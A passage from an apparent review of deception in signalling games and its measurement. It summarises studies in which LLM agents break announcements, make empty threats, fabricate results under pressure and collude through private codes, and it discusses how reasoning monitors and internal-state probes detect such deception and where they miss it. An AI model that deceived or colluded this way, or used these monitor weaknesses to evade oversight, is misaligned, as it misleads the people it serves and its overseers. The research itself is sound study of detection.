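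Experience did not always reduce deception. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that, while GPT agents kept breaking at least 90% of theirs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the GPT agents' rate rose from 10% to more than a third. A broken announcement doesn't always harm anyone. Llama agents broke 98.4% of theirs in the Diner's Dilemma by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which earned them close to the best shared payoff.

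GPT agents that kept deceiving one another gave trust ratings of about 1.0 to 1.2, while Claude's average rating rose from 1.0 to 2.9 as its announcements became more truthful. Deception therefore lowered stated trust, but lower trust did not always protect the receiver.

This was clearest in mixed groups playing the Diner's Dilemma. A single Llama agent had an average payoff of 0.82 when playing with four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 while they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute these gaps, which lasted for all ten rounds, to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other models treated them as cheap talk. If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, these payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude.

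Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing exploitation of a convention, but the majority exploited Llama's readiness to cooperate rather than a usually true signal like the one in section 4. A hauler in that section does better to travel when m₀ is true, whereas a diner does better in the current round by ordering the expensive dish even if every announcement is true. No level of reliability would therefore justify following the others. Ordering the cheap dish could benefit a diner only by encouraging the others to cooperate later, which didn't happen.

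In groups that mixed GPT and Claude, the agents became honest about their selfish orders but kept making them. At first, both models announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4. Payoffs stayed at 2 throughout because no agent's order depended on the announcements.

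#### Threats in the sustainability game

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents, all running GPT-5 mini, compete for up to 40 turns. The agents build industry and armies, attack their neighbours and use up a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Each agent can declare whom it will attack next turn, or that it will not attack. After 96 exploratory runs, the researchers focused on settings where the biosphere was less likely to run out. They then compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did next.

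Without permission to lie, 44% of declarations were false, compared with 65% when the prompt said that lying was allowed. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, and the formulas in section 4 have no term for permission, so a model based on payoffs alone can't explain the difference. In most false declarations, the agent threatened an attack and then either didn't attack or attacked a different target. In at most 2% of all declarations, the agent promised peace and then attacked. Some of the mismatches may have been changes of plan, because a neighbour's army can grow between the declaration and the attack.

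In the reputation condition, agents saw how consistently each neighbour had kept its word. This barely changed the overall lie rate, although broken promises of peace became rarer. The share of the biosphere that survived rose from 40% to 54% when agents had no permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% when they did. Agents had the information they needed to distrust habitual liars, but Bhandary and colleagues compared declarations with the sender's later acts, not with how neighbours responded, so the results can't show whether lying reduced trust.

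In a separate disclosure condition, the researchers told agents how much of the biosphere remained. The lie rate stayed between 65% and 70%, but agents made more empty threats and switched targets less often. When the biosphere started large, agents who knew its size preserved 57% of it, compared with 73% for agents who didn't. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which reports that disclosure reduced depletion. The "gaslighting" in the paper's subtitle refers to the researchers falsely telling every agent that green industry could restore the biosphere.

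#### Hidden impostors

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports 1,100 simulated games of *Among Us* with four to eight players, all running Llama 3.2. Hidden impostors try to kill the crewmates, who meet to discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject. The setting resembles butterfly mimicry because crewmates hear similar statements from honest players and impostors and cannot tell them apart.

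Another model, Gemini, labelled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, meaning vague or evasive language, and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Biased senders in Crawford and Sobel's model are vague too, but Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages false statements more than evasive ones. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no reason to mislead, so the labels may partly reflect the agents' ordinary style.

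Equivocation increased with the number of ejections, but none of the types of deception reliably predicted who won. Crewmates could respond to suspicious statements by voting, and the game revealed each ejected player's role. However, an ejected impostor could not lie again and so never had to win back trust. Crewmates' style of speech hardly changed between rounds. The study did not measure whether crewmates believed later statements less after discovering a lie.

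#### Cheap talk and steadier behaviour

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested whether messages make repeated play more stable. Four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played four games in six settings, such as business and international relations. In total, 19,200 pairs of agents played ten rounds each. When agents could send one sentence before acting, the rate at which they switched actions between rounds fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Messages made play significantly more stable in 71 of 96 comparisons and significantly less stable in five.

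The average payoff rose as well, but the study didn't measure whether the messages were true. Part of the effect may have had little to do with their content. In a test that kept the history of play fixed, the partner's message reduced one model's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, while unrelated filler text reduced it by 7.4. For another model, the filler reduced switching at least as much as the message did.

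Receivers can interpret the same words differently after different behaviour by their partner. In two of the models, the effect of a selfish message relative to a cooperative one reversed depending on what the partner had just done. This doesn't show that a lie reduced later trust, because the researchers did not identify which messages were lies.

### Honest advice and opportunistic lies

In both the adviser benchmark and the promise experiments, the models acted as if the other side would not adjust. The advisers added their bias to the state, which is the best possible strategy against a receiver that takes numbers literally. In the promise experiments, the models broke promises, which is often the best choice if everyone else keeps theirs. The two results are therefore more similar than they look, even though the benchmark seems to show models staying honest when their incentives favour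 dishonesty and the promise experiments seem to show the reverse. Telling the advisers that honesty was important, instead of telling them to maximize their payoff, made almost no difference.

Pressure can also turn a model that is usually honest into one that usually deceives. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, gave nine recent models 1,532 pairs of professional tasks. The two versions of each task were the same except that one added pressure, an incentive, a gap in oversight or a conflict between goals. Another model judged whether the agent had misrepresented the facts. These are some of the results for long tasks with several steps:

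| Model | Deception in the neutral version | Deception in the other version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Across all nine models, the average increase on these tasks was 56 percentage points. Grok 4.5 had one of the lowest neutral rates but the highest rate under pressure, so the neutral rate can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour under pressure. This is evidence against the idea that training gives each model a fixed reluctance to lie. These tasks had no receiver with its own payoffs, so they too measure willingness to mislead.

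Self-interest also doesn't explain the effect of permission in the sustainability game, or why the Llama agents that announced a selfish order then cooperated. Payoffs alone therefore aren't enough to predict what a language model will do the first time it plays. The evolutionary models might still predict where a population ends up after repeatedly learning from its payoffs, but none of these experiments tested that.

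### How to test the hybrid equilibrium directly

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) came closer to testing the costs that matter in section 4. In its game, one model describes something such as a job applicant or a used car, and another can pay to check some of the claims. One comparison removed both the cost of making claims and the option to check them. The sender then invented and exaggerated much more, and the receiver became more suspicious, even of true claims. Because the comparison made both changes at once, it can't separate their effects. In the hybrid equilibrium, changing the sender's payoffs should have a different effect from changing the receiver's, so a direct test has to vary them separately.

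The modified ore game from section 4, in which a successful lie gains the scout 1, would work well. Let c be the scout's cost of sending m₀, G the hauler's gain from a good trip and L its loss from a wasted one. If half of all sites have ore, the equilibrium lie rate is G/L and the response rate is c, as long as L is greater than G and c is between 0 and 1:

| Hauler's loss relative to its gain (L/G) | Scout's cost of sending m₀ (c) | Lie rate | Reliability | Response rate |
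|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 25% | 80% | 60% |
| 9 | 0.6 | 11% | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 25% | 80% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 25% | 80% | 90% |

Changing the hauler's payoffs should change only the lie rate, and changing the scout's cost, c, should change only the response rate. Most other explanations predict something different. For example, scouts that weighed only their own costs would lie less as c rose.

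A scout that was reluctant to harm the hauler might also lie less when wasted trips became more damaging, which would look like the equilibrium effect. The experimenter can rule this out by hiding the hauler's payoffs from the scout. The scout could then learn about them only from how often haulers responded.

The same design could measure a reluctance to lie. If training made a scout act as if each lie reduced its payoff by an extra 0.2, lying would break even at a response rate of 80% instead of 60% when c is 0.6. The lie rate would stay at 25%, because the hauler's payoffs still determine it. In equilibrium, a moderate reluctance to lie would make receivers more trusting without making senders more honest. Only a reluctance of 0.4 or more would allow full honesty.

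A sender may also be more honest with a receiver it expects to meet again, because honesty builds credibility, according to a 1985 result by Sobel cited in *The Confidence Game* (2026). Scouts and haulers should therefore meet anonymously and change partners every round. Each hauler would still need a record of its past trips to learn how reliable m₀ was.

An experiment could separate adaptation within a conversation from a learned convention by comparing two groups of agents. The first group would rely only on a record of past rounds in the prompt. In the second, the experimenter would also update the models' weights according to their payoffs. Both groups would then meet new partners with an empty record. If the second group kept its lie and response rates while the first returned to its original behaviour, the second would have learned a convention. Some runs should use "there is ore at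 this site" as the signal and others a codeword that gained its meaning through play. The theory predicts that the English sentence will change how much haulers trust the signal at first, but not the levels at which the lie and response rates settle.

Averages alone would not confirm the prediction, because a population that cycles, as in section 5, can have the same averages. The experimenter therefore has to follow both rates over time and check individual agents too. A hauler that responds to each signal with a 60% chance switches between responding and not responding on 48% of consecutive signals. Without messages, two of the models tested by Lorè and colleagues switched actions more than 90% of the time, which random choice can't produce. A hauler that alternated this way would respond to about half of all signals, but a scout that noticed the pattern could lie only in the rounds when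 the hauler was due to travel.

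## Reading the messages: what monitoring can and cannot show

In an experiment, the researcher knows every state and payoff. Someone monitoring a system already in use may have only a log of its messages. To decide whether those messages are deceptive, the analyst has to answer four questions, and each needs different data. The table gives the answers for the begging example at its equilibrium, where half of the children are needy, a quarter of the healthy ones beg and parents respond to 60% of begging:

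| Question | Data needed | Answer in the begging example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the message depend on the state? | Messages and states | Yes, by 0.55 bits |
| Does the receiver's act depend on the message? | Messages and acts | Yes, by 0.35 bits |
| Is the message false? | The state behind each message, and the message's accepted meaning | One begging signal in five is false |
| Does the sender gain from the false message? | The sender's payoffs | It gains 0.042 if the parent responds and loses 0.063 if not |

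The last row is easy to misread because lying brings no average gain at a hybrid equilibrium. An analyst who compared healthy children who beg with healthy children who stay silent would find no difference in payoff, even though healthy children beg only because parents sometimes respond. A positive average gain suggests that lying is about to spread, but false messages can still be deceptive when the average gain is zero.

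### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, named two of these relationships. Positive signalling means that a sender's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiver's behaviour. Most measures then in use tested only for positive signalling, on the natural assumption that agents would not signal if nobody listened.

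Their experiment showed that this assumption can fail. Two agents played a game whose payoffs changed at random every round. Both saw the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. After training, an agent's message helped predict its own next act, as if the agents had learned to announce their intentions. In the version with two acts, the mutual information between message and act was 0.202, compared with almost zero for random messages.

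Lowe and colleagues then trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. The messages these agents sent predicted their acts just as well, with a score of 0.198. This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its act and its message, and those layers had learned to sort situations by the act they called for. The message output reflected this sorting even when the researchers did not train it. When each agent had a separate network for messages, the score fell to 0.028. The agents had little reason to listen, since they could predict each other's acts about as well from the payoffs alone.

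To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. The analyst keeps everything else the receiver sees fixed, swaps in each possible message and records how the receiver's behaviour changes. For one situation, the influence is

Σ P(m) P(a | m) log₂ [P(a | m) / P(a)]

where P(m) is the probability that the sender would send message m, P(a | m) is the probability that the receiver chooses act a after m, and the sum runs over every pairing of a message and an act. The analyst then averages over situations. A parent that responds to 60% of begging and never to silence gives the 0.35 bits in the table above. In the trained agents' two-act game, changing the message made almost no difference in 89% of test situations. With eight acts, the figure was 99.9%.

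Doing the calculation for each round before averaging matters because pooling the rounds first can hide the messages' influence. Suppose a sender truthfully announces its next act and the receiver always chooses the best reply, which changes from round to round with the payoffs. In the pooled data, each message may precede each act equally often, so the receiver seems to ignore the messages even though it responds to every one.

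Listening can also occur without signalling. If every child begged and parents kept responding, the begging would carry no information but would still cause the parents to give food. An observer could not detect this effect from a log, because the log would contain no silent children for comparison. An experimenter would have to remove the begging signal from some encounters to see the effect.

### Better comparisons

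Lowe and colleagues defined listening by comparison with a blank message, but warned that a neural network may behave oddly when it receives a blank it never saw in training, so its behaviour can change even if the real messages contained nothing useful. Much of the later work has looked for a better comparison.

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, measured how much a receiver listens by how many alternative messages would have changed its action. A receiver that reacts to a message's arrival but not its content therefore scores low.

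Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, measured the effect of receiving a message separately from the effect of its content. They studied language models that send each other internal numerical representations instead of text. The receiver got either the sender's message about the current problem, a message about a different problem, a message it had generated itself, or nothing. On school mathematics problems, the sender's messages lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two models by 1 percentage point. This was the net result of two larger effects that nearly cancelled out, since a message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and content about the right problem raised it by 5.17.

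On harder problems, messages raised the same model's accuracy by 15 points, but messages about a different problem still raised it by 8.33 points. More than half of the apparent benefit of communication therefore did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 60 to 100 problems, but they show why a higher team score is weak evidence that agents are exchanging information.

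Researchers have made similar comparisons with text. Lorè and colleagues replayed decisions with the partner's words attributed to the receiver itself, to test whether the apparent source matters. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) reran 959 recorded exchanges under five conditions, including a neutral message of the same length, a changed sender label and a message that arrived after the receiver had committed to an action.

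Analysts also need to correct for receivers that act partly at random. A parent that responds to 60% of begging will often treat two identical signals differently, so when an analyst edits a message and the receiver acts differently, the edit may not be the cause. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, collected several replies to the unchanged message and subtracted the variation among them from the apparent effect of an edit.

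That study compared how two receivers reacted when a message was reworded without changing its meaning. One was the sender's partner in a simulated market, and the other was an outsider placed in the partner's position. When the sender and partner shared a private code, rewording affected the partner's prices much more than the outsider's, with a gap of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. Without collusion, the gap was close to zero. Monitors that only read the messages did much worse. A language model that read every seller's messages reported collusion in nine of ten markets where there was none, and one that read only the suspected sender's messages did not report collusion in any of 50 markets.

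The sellers in this test did not know about the measure, and Denamganaï had supplied their code, so the result may not carry over to agents that develop their own. The measure also found nothing when a shared bonus led two sellers to collude without a code. It detects whether a receiver is using a private channel, not whether anyone is lying.

### Numbers exchanged between language models

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) looked for both signalling and listening in messages with no agreed meaning. They ran 26,880 games with four older language models. In each game, two copies of the same model, each with a cooperative or a selfish personality, chose whether to cooperate in one of four types of game. In one condition, the prompt told the agents to send each other a message of ten numbers. In another, it told them to output ten random numbers. In a third,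 a program supplied random numbers instead.

The models' numbers were more predictable than the program's in all 128 combinations of model, game and condition. When the models were told to communicate in decimal numbers, their five most common numbers made up 65% to 100% of their output in single-round games. Many of these numbers were payoffs from the game. In Harmony, for example, where both players earn 5 by cooperating, 65% of the numbers GPT-4o sent were fives.

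To test for listening, Buscemi and colleagues measured the mutual information between the most common number in a message and the receiver's act. They then shuffled the messages among runs 300 times and checked how often a link at least as strong appeared by chance. These are the results for single-round games, where the players have no shared history that could produce a link:

| Source of the numbers | Combinations with a significant link |
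|---|---|
| Model told to communicate | 21 of 60 |
| Model told to output random numbers | 23 of 57 |
| Random-number program | 0 of 53 |

Chance alone should produce about three significant links in each row. The program's numbers are a control for noise, and the models' acts showed no sign of depending on which random numbers they received. Receiving random numbers at all could still change behaviour. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of cooperative Mistral Large agents cooperated 59% of the time when the program supplied the numbers, compared with 95% in the other conditions. The program's messages contained many more distinct numbers than the models' messages, which might have made a link harder to detect. A second test avoided this problem by using the average size of the numbers. It found significant links in 28 of 117 combinations for the models' numbers and 3 of 53 for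 the program's.

When the two agents have different personalities, the shuffle test can suggest that they respond to messages even if they don't. As Buscemi and colleagues describe it, the test pools both agents' decisions. In the game Snowdrift, the most common exchange had the cooperative agent sending threes and cooperating while the selfish agent sent fives and defected. The agent that received fives therefore cooperated, and the one that received threes defected, so their decisions would appear to depend on the messages even if neither agent had read them. The noise control cannot detect this, because the program's numbers are unrelated to personality. Shuffling messages only among agents with the same personality would help, as would editing the messages and rerunning the decisions.

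The agents sometimes did read the numbers. In one game, the cooperative agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence. The selfish agent replied with a later stretch of the same sequence, including the next two terms, and then defected. Even so, Buscemi and colleagues found no shared code. In Stag Hunt, the cooperative agent cooperated in nine games and defected in nine others after the same exchange of numbers. Because the messages had no accepted meaning, none of them could be called false.

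### Why message counts are ambiguous

Even when a signal does have an accepted meaning, the number of times senders use it reveals little about how often they lie. If a share p of children are needy and all of them beg, and healthy children beg with probability ℓ, the share of all children that beg is

s = p + (1 − p)ℓ

In the begging example, p is 50% and ℓ is 25%, so 62.5% of children beg. But the same rate would appear if 62.5% of children were needy and none of them lied. There are many possibilities in between:

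| Share of children that are needy | Lie rate | Share that beg | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 62.5% | 80% |
| 55% | 17% | 62.5% | 88% |
| 60% | 6% | 62.5% | 96% |
| 62.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 100% |

If encounters are independent, all four populations produce logs with the same statistical properties, so no count, entropy measure or text classifier applied to the messages can distinguish them. A separate estimate of how many children are needy would help, but it has to be accurate, because an error of five percentage points changes the estimated lie rate from 25% to 17%.

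An analyst can also infer the lie rate from the parents' payoffs if the population is at the hybrid equilibrium. Begging must then be 80% reliable, which fixes the lie rate at 25%. But this assumes that the population has settled, which is often what the analyst wants to find out.

Knowing who sent each message can also help if each child's need varies independently between encounters. An honest child that is needy half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of begging ten times in a row, so habitual false beggars soon stand out. But no child stands out if all of them lie equally often, and if need persists across encounters, a child that begs every time may be hungry rather than lying.

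### Checking messages against the true state

The ambiguity disappears if the analyst learns the true state behind a random sample of signals. Suppose 62.5% of children beg and a fifth of the checked signals turn out to be false. Then 50% of all children are needy and beg, while 12.5% are healthy and beg. If all needy children beg, half of all children are healthy, and the lie rate among them is 12.5/50, or 25%. If some needy children may stay silent, the analyst also has to check a sample of silent children.

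The number of checks depends on the size of the change the analyst wants to detect. In the begging example, parents break even when 20% of signals are false. At 30% they lose by responding, and the lie rate is 43%. To tell 20% (p₀) from 30% (p₁), the standard approximation gives

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

= (0.658 + 0.386)² / 0.01 ≈ 109

The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the actual share of false signals is still 20%. The test is one-sided because the analyst is looking only for an increase. The value 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of raising the alarm when the share has reached 30%. The analyst would check 109 signals and raise the alarm if 29 or more were false. Since 62.5% of children beg, 109 signals take about 174 encounters to collect.

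Smaller changes need many more checks:

| Increase in the share of false signals | Checked signals needed |
|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 29 |
| 20% to 30% | 109 |
| 20% to 25% | 419 |

A sample of 109 signals can detect a large change but gives only a rough estimate of the lie rate. If 20% of the checked signals are false, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 12% to 28%, which corresponds to a lie rate between 17% and 31%.

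The formula also assumes the checked signals are independent. If a quarter of children always beg and the rest are honest, signals from the same child tend to be alike, because an honest child's are all true while a habitual beggar's are false half the time. Checking five signals from each child would raise the required number of signals from 109 to about 260.

How the analyst selects signals also matters. A hauler in the ore game finds out whether m₀ was true only if it travels to the site. Random trips provide a fair sample, but if haulers travel mainly for scouts they trust, records of their trips will make the signals look more reliable than they are. Checking only suspicious messages will make the signals look less reliable than they are.

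### What changes over time suggest

Suppose the share of children that beg rises from 62.5% to 70%. If half of children are still needy and lying has increased, the lie rate is now 40% and 29% of signals are false. If the lie rate is still 25% but 60% of children are now needy, only 14% of signals are false. Both cases produce the same message counts, but checking about 45 signals would distinguish them at the error rate and power used above.

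An observer who also records how often parents respond can separate several possibilities:

| Likely explanation | Share that beg | Share of begging that is false | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Rises and falls repeatedly | Peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the response rate | Rises and falls repeatedly |
| Collapse because all children beg | Rises to 100% and stays there | Rises to the share of children that are healthy and stays there | Stops depending on need |
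| Collapse into silence | Falls to zero and stays there | Nothing left to check | Falls to zero beforehand |
| More children are needy | Rises | Falls at first, then recovers | Rises after the change |

The timing in the first row follows from the cycle in section 5. In the last row, begging first becomes more reliable, which encourages parents to respond and so makes lying more rewarding. If 60% of children remain needy, the population balances again when 20% of signals are false, but by then the lie rate is 37.5%. An analyst who compared only the share of false signals before and after would miss the increase in lying.

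An analyst who spreads checks evenly over a long period can miss a cycle. In the cycle described in section 5, the share of false signals ranges from 9% to 31%, but the average lie rate exactly equals its equilibrium value. To detect the swing, the analyst would need about 50 checks near the high point and another 50 near the low point.

### When errors look like lies

False messages can come from faulty sensors, misunderstandings or random exploration. In section 3, m₀ was 80% reliable both in the population with faulty scouts and in the one where a quarter of the scouts were exploiters, so checking only m₀ messages could never distinguish the two.

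Checking m₁ messages can often distinguish exploiters from a faulty sensor. An exploiter has no reason to send m₁ from a site with ore, so in the population with exploiters every m₁ is true. If a sensor is wrong one time in five at both kinds of site, a fifth of the m₁ messages are false. If 14 checked m₁ messages are all true, a faulty sensor is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only 4% of the time.

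This test fails if the sensor errs only by reporting ore that isn't there. The analyst must then change the scouts' incentives and see whether the errors continue. Xu and colleagues use the same principle to separate deception from lack of ability in language models, using the paired tasks described in section 7, where the facts are known. A model that misreports because it can't do the task should do so in both the neutral version and the one with an inducement, whereas deception that depends on the inducement should be much rarer in the neutral version.

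False messages that come from random exploration are harder to classify, since an agent that is still learning may send one by accident and then repeat it because it led to a reward. At first, such messages should be about as common in states where the sender gains nothing from them as in states where it benefits. As learning continues, they should become concentrated in the states where it benefits.

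### Reading the sender's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they send a message. If the reasoning includes a fact that the message contradicts, the contradiction is unlikely to be an honest mistake.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model as a monitor in negotiations over a used car. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and had instructions not to reveal it. The monitor read the seller's reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer whenever it detected deception. The researchers reviewed 60 of its alerts and judged 50 of them correct, a precision of 83%. In one pairing of models, buyers walked away from 41% of negotiations with the monitor and about 8% without it.

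The monitor's precision was 90% and 95% for two large seller models but only 65% for the smallest one, which sometimes lost track of its role or wrote incoherently. The monitor mistook some of this confusion for deception. Against the same small buyer, the smallest seller triggered 179 alerts in 100 negotiations and a much larger seller triggered 108. Allowing for false alerts reduces these figures to about 116 and 97, so most of the apparent difference in deception disappears. This correction is rough because it relies on only 20 reviewed alerts for each seller model.

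The researchers reviewed only messages that had triggered an alert, so the results don't show how many deceptions the monitor missed or what share of honest messages triggered an alert (the false-positive rate). Since every seller had instructions to hide the fault, precision would probably be lower among sellers that are usually honest.

### Reading internal representations

Other detectors, called probes, use the values a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Researchers train probes on examples of honest and deceptive behaviour. They often report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 50% is no better than chance.

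A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 97.9%. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, it detected 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 18.9%. The false-alarm rates are per turn, and a run can contain many turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate would produce at least one in about a third of honest 20-turn runs. The probe read the internal states of a second model that processed a record of the run, not those of the Gemini model that had falsified the information, so it could detect only what was recoverable from that record.

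Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, examined the agent's own internal states. They gave a model tasks it could not complete because a tool or file was missing, then observed whether it admitted this or fabricated a result. Their detector, which used only internal states from before the step that revealed the model's response, had an AUROC of 89.4%. A version that ignored the last seven of those steps did about as well, at 90.4%. The detector found almost no signal at the start of a run, with an average score of 51.2% after one step, but the average rose to 80.0% after ten.

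Li and colleagues don't state a false-positive rate, but one can be calculated from a later experiment in which they altered the runs the detector had flagged. The detector flagged 216 of 250 deceptive runs (86%) and 48 of 250 honest ones, a false-positive rate of 19%. The study used a single model. The researchers labelled each run by the agent's behaviour, so the detector predicts fabrication but doesn't prove that the agent intended to deceive.

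Half the runs in that test were deceptive, which also makes the detector look more precise than it would be in ordinary use. If only ten runs in 1,000 were deceptive, it would correctly flag about nine of them, along with 190 honest runs. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) likewise trains its probe on equal numbers of honest and colluding agents, a balance that monitored systems are unlikely to have.

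| Study | What the detector reads | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffey and colleagues | Seller's written reasoning and messages | Not measured | 10 of 60 reviewed alerts |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | A second model's internal states | 56.8% of falsifying runs | 2% of neutral turns |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | A second model's internal states | 18.9% of falsifying runs | 1% of neutral turns |
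| Li and colleagues | The agent's own internal states | 86% of deceptive runs | 19% of honest runs |

The false-alarm figures have different denominators, so we can't use them to rank the detectors. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that direct comparisons between probes and monitors that read text have had mixed results, and that models may represent different forms of deception in different ways. So a probe trained on fabricated files might not detect a false signal in a game.

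Detectors that use a sender's written reasoning or internal states can provide evidence that the message's text lacks. The reasoning can show that the sender knew the truth, and the internal states can give a warning before the sender produces the message. Small networks like those in section 6 write no reasoning, so the closest equivalent is an interpreter trained on honest agents' messages. None of these methods can show whether the receiver acted on the message, which requires a test of listening.

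A detector can also help estimate a lie rate, even if its individual alarms are unreliable. With the 86% and 19% rates from Li and colleagues' experiment, it would flag about 33% of signals if 20% were false and 39% if 30% were false. Telling these two lie rates apart would take about 310 signals instead of 109, but the analyst would not have to find out the true state behind each one. The estimate depends on knowing the detector's error rates accurately, and these can change when the senders or their tasks change, so the analyst would still have to check some signals against the truth.

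## Keeping or restoring informative messages

Checking messages against the truth shows how often senders lie. It can also discourage lying if a sender loses something each time a check exposes a false signal. Other remedies change either how receivers decide whether to respond or what the channel can carry, without changing what the sender gains from lying.

### Audits and fines

In the begging example, food is worth 0.105 to a healthy child and begging costs it 0.063, so a lie gains it 0.042 when parents always respond. Suppose an auditor checks a share x of begging signals and imposes a fine F for each false one. Full honesty is stable if

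0.063 + xF ≥ 0.105

The expected fine, xF, must therefore be at least 0.042. An auditor who checks 10% of signals needs a fine of at least 0.42. Rarer checks need larger fines, but a fine can't exceed the sender's fitness. A healthy child that begs and gets food has a fitness of 0.937, so even a fine of 0.937 would be too small if the auditor checked fewer than about 4.5% of signals.

A smaller expected fine has a less obvious effect:

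| Expected fine for a lie | Lie rate | Response rate | Information in parents' acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.021 | 25% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 0.041 | 25% | 99% | 0.52 bits |
| 0.042 or more | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |

With an expected fine of 0.021, a healthy child breaks even when parents respond 80% of the time (0.105r = 0.084). The lie rate settles at 25%, as it did in section 4 when begging reduced the child's payoff more, because it depends on the parents' payoffs, which the fine has not changed. A developer who raised the fine in small steps would see no lasting drop in lying until the last step, and might give up before reaching it.

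Parents gain nothing from a fine that is too small to make begging fully honest. At the original equilibrium, they are about 0.02 worse off per encounter than if no child ever begged, and an expected fine of 0.021 does not change this. Under full honesty, they are 0.014 better off than if no child begged. If parents pay for the audits, a fine that is too small leaves them worse off than no fine, although needy children get food more often.

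These figures are for a settled population, an auditor who makes no mistakes and a fine that liars pay whether or not the parent responds. If only successful liars pay, an expected fine of 0.021 raises the response rate to 75% instead of 80%, but the threshold for full honesty is still 0.042. Occasional mistakes by the auditor matter little here, because a needy child gains 0.642 by begging when parents always respond. They would matter more where honest senders gained only slightly from being believed.

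A learning agent discovers the fine for lying only when it is fined. If the auditor checks 10% of signals, ten lies in a row have a 35% chance of going unpunished, and the chance rises to 90% if it checks only 1%. Frequent checks with small fines should therefore teach honesty faster than rare checks with large fines, even when the expected fine is the same.

A fine can also create a partly honest convention where none existed. In section 2's ore game, the scout gains 1 when the hauler leaves, whether or not there is ore, so without a fine there is no equilibrium in which the hauler's choice depends on whether there is ore. If the hauler loses four times as much from a wasted trip as it gains from a good one, an expected fine of 0.6 on false signals produces the same 25% lie rate and 60% response rate seen earlier, even though the scout loses nothing by sending a true signal. An expected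 fine of 1 makes full honesty stable.

In other games, reducing the payoff from lying may reduce lying more smoothly. *Information-theoretic models of deception*, which simulated agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, found that the survival of deceivers was highly sensitive to how much deceiving reduced their payoff. Even a very small group of deceivers that appeared only briefly could tip those populations towards exploitation, which is a reason to start audits before the first exploiter arrives. Audits also have to continue when all agents are honest and there are no lies to find, because stopping them would bring back the motive to lie.

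### Changing the sender's rewards

A designer who controls the rewards can make lying unattractive without checking anything by giving the sender a stake in the receiver's losses. In the begging game, this stake is k, the weight each player puts on the other's fitness. A healthy child stops gaining from a lie once 0.3 − 0.39k falls to 0.063, which requires raising k from 0.5 to about 0.61.

The designer should raise only the sender's weight. If both weights rise to 0.55, parents also care more about healthy children, so they tolerate begging that is less reliable, and the lie rate climbs from 25% to 47%. If only the child's weight rises to 0.55, the lie rate stays at 25% and the response rate rises to 74%. As with fines, an increase that doesn't reach the threshold doesn't reduce lying. The approach also fails against an exploiter that someone else has trained.

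### Why the liar should pay and not the message

A fee on every message can also keep senders honest, but it charges those who tell the truth. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out in general form why that charge is unnecessary. Let B be the sender's benefit from an amount z of some resource, and let ẑ be the amount the receiver wants to give. Everything else that signalling does to the sender's fitness goes into a trade-off function T. When the two simply add up, honesty is stable if

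T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

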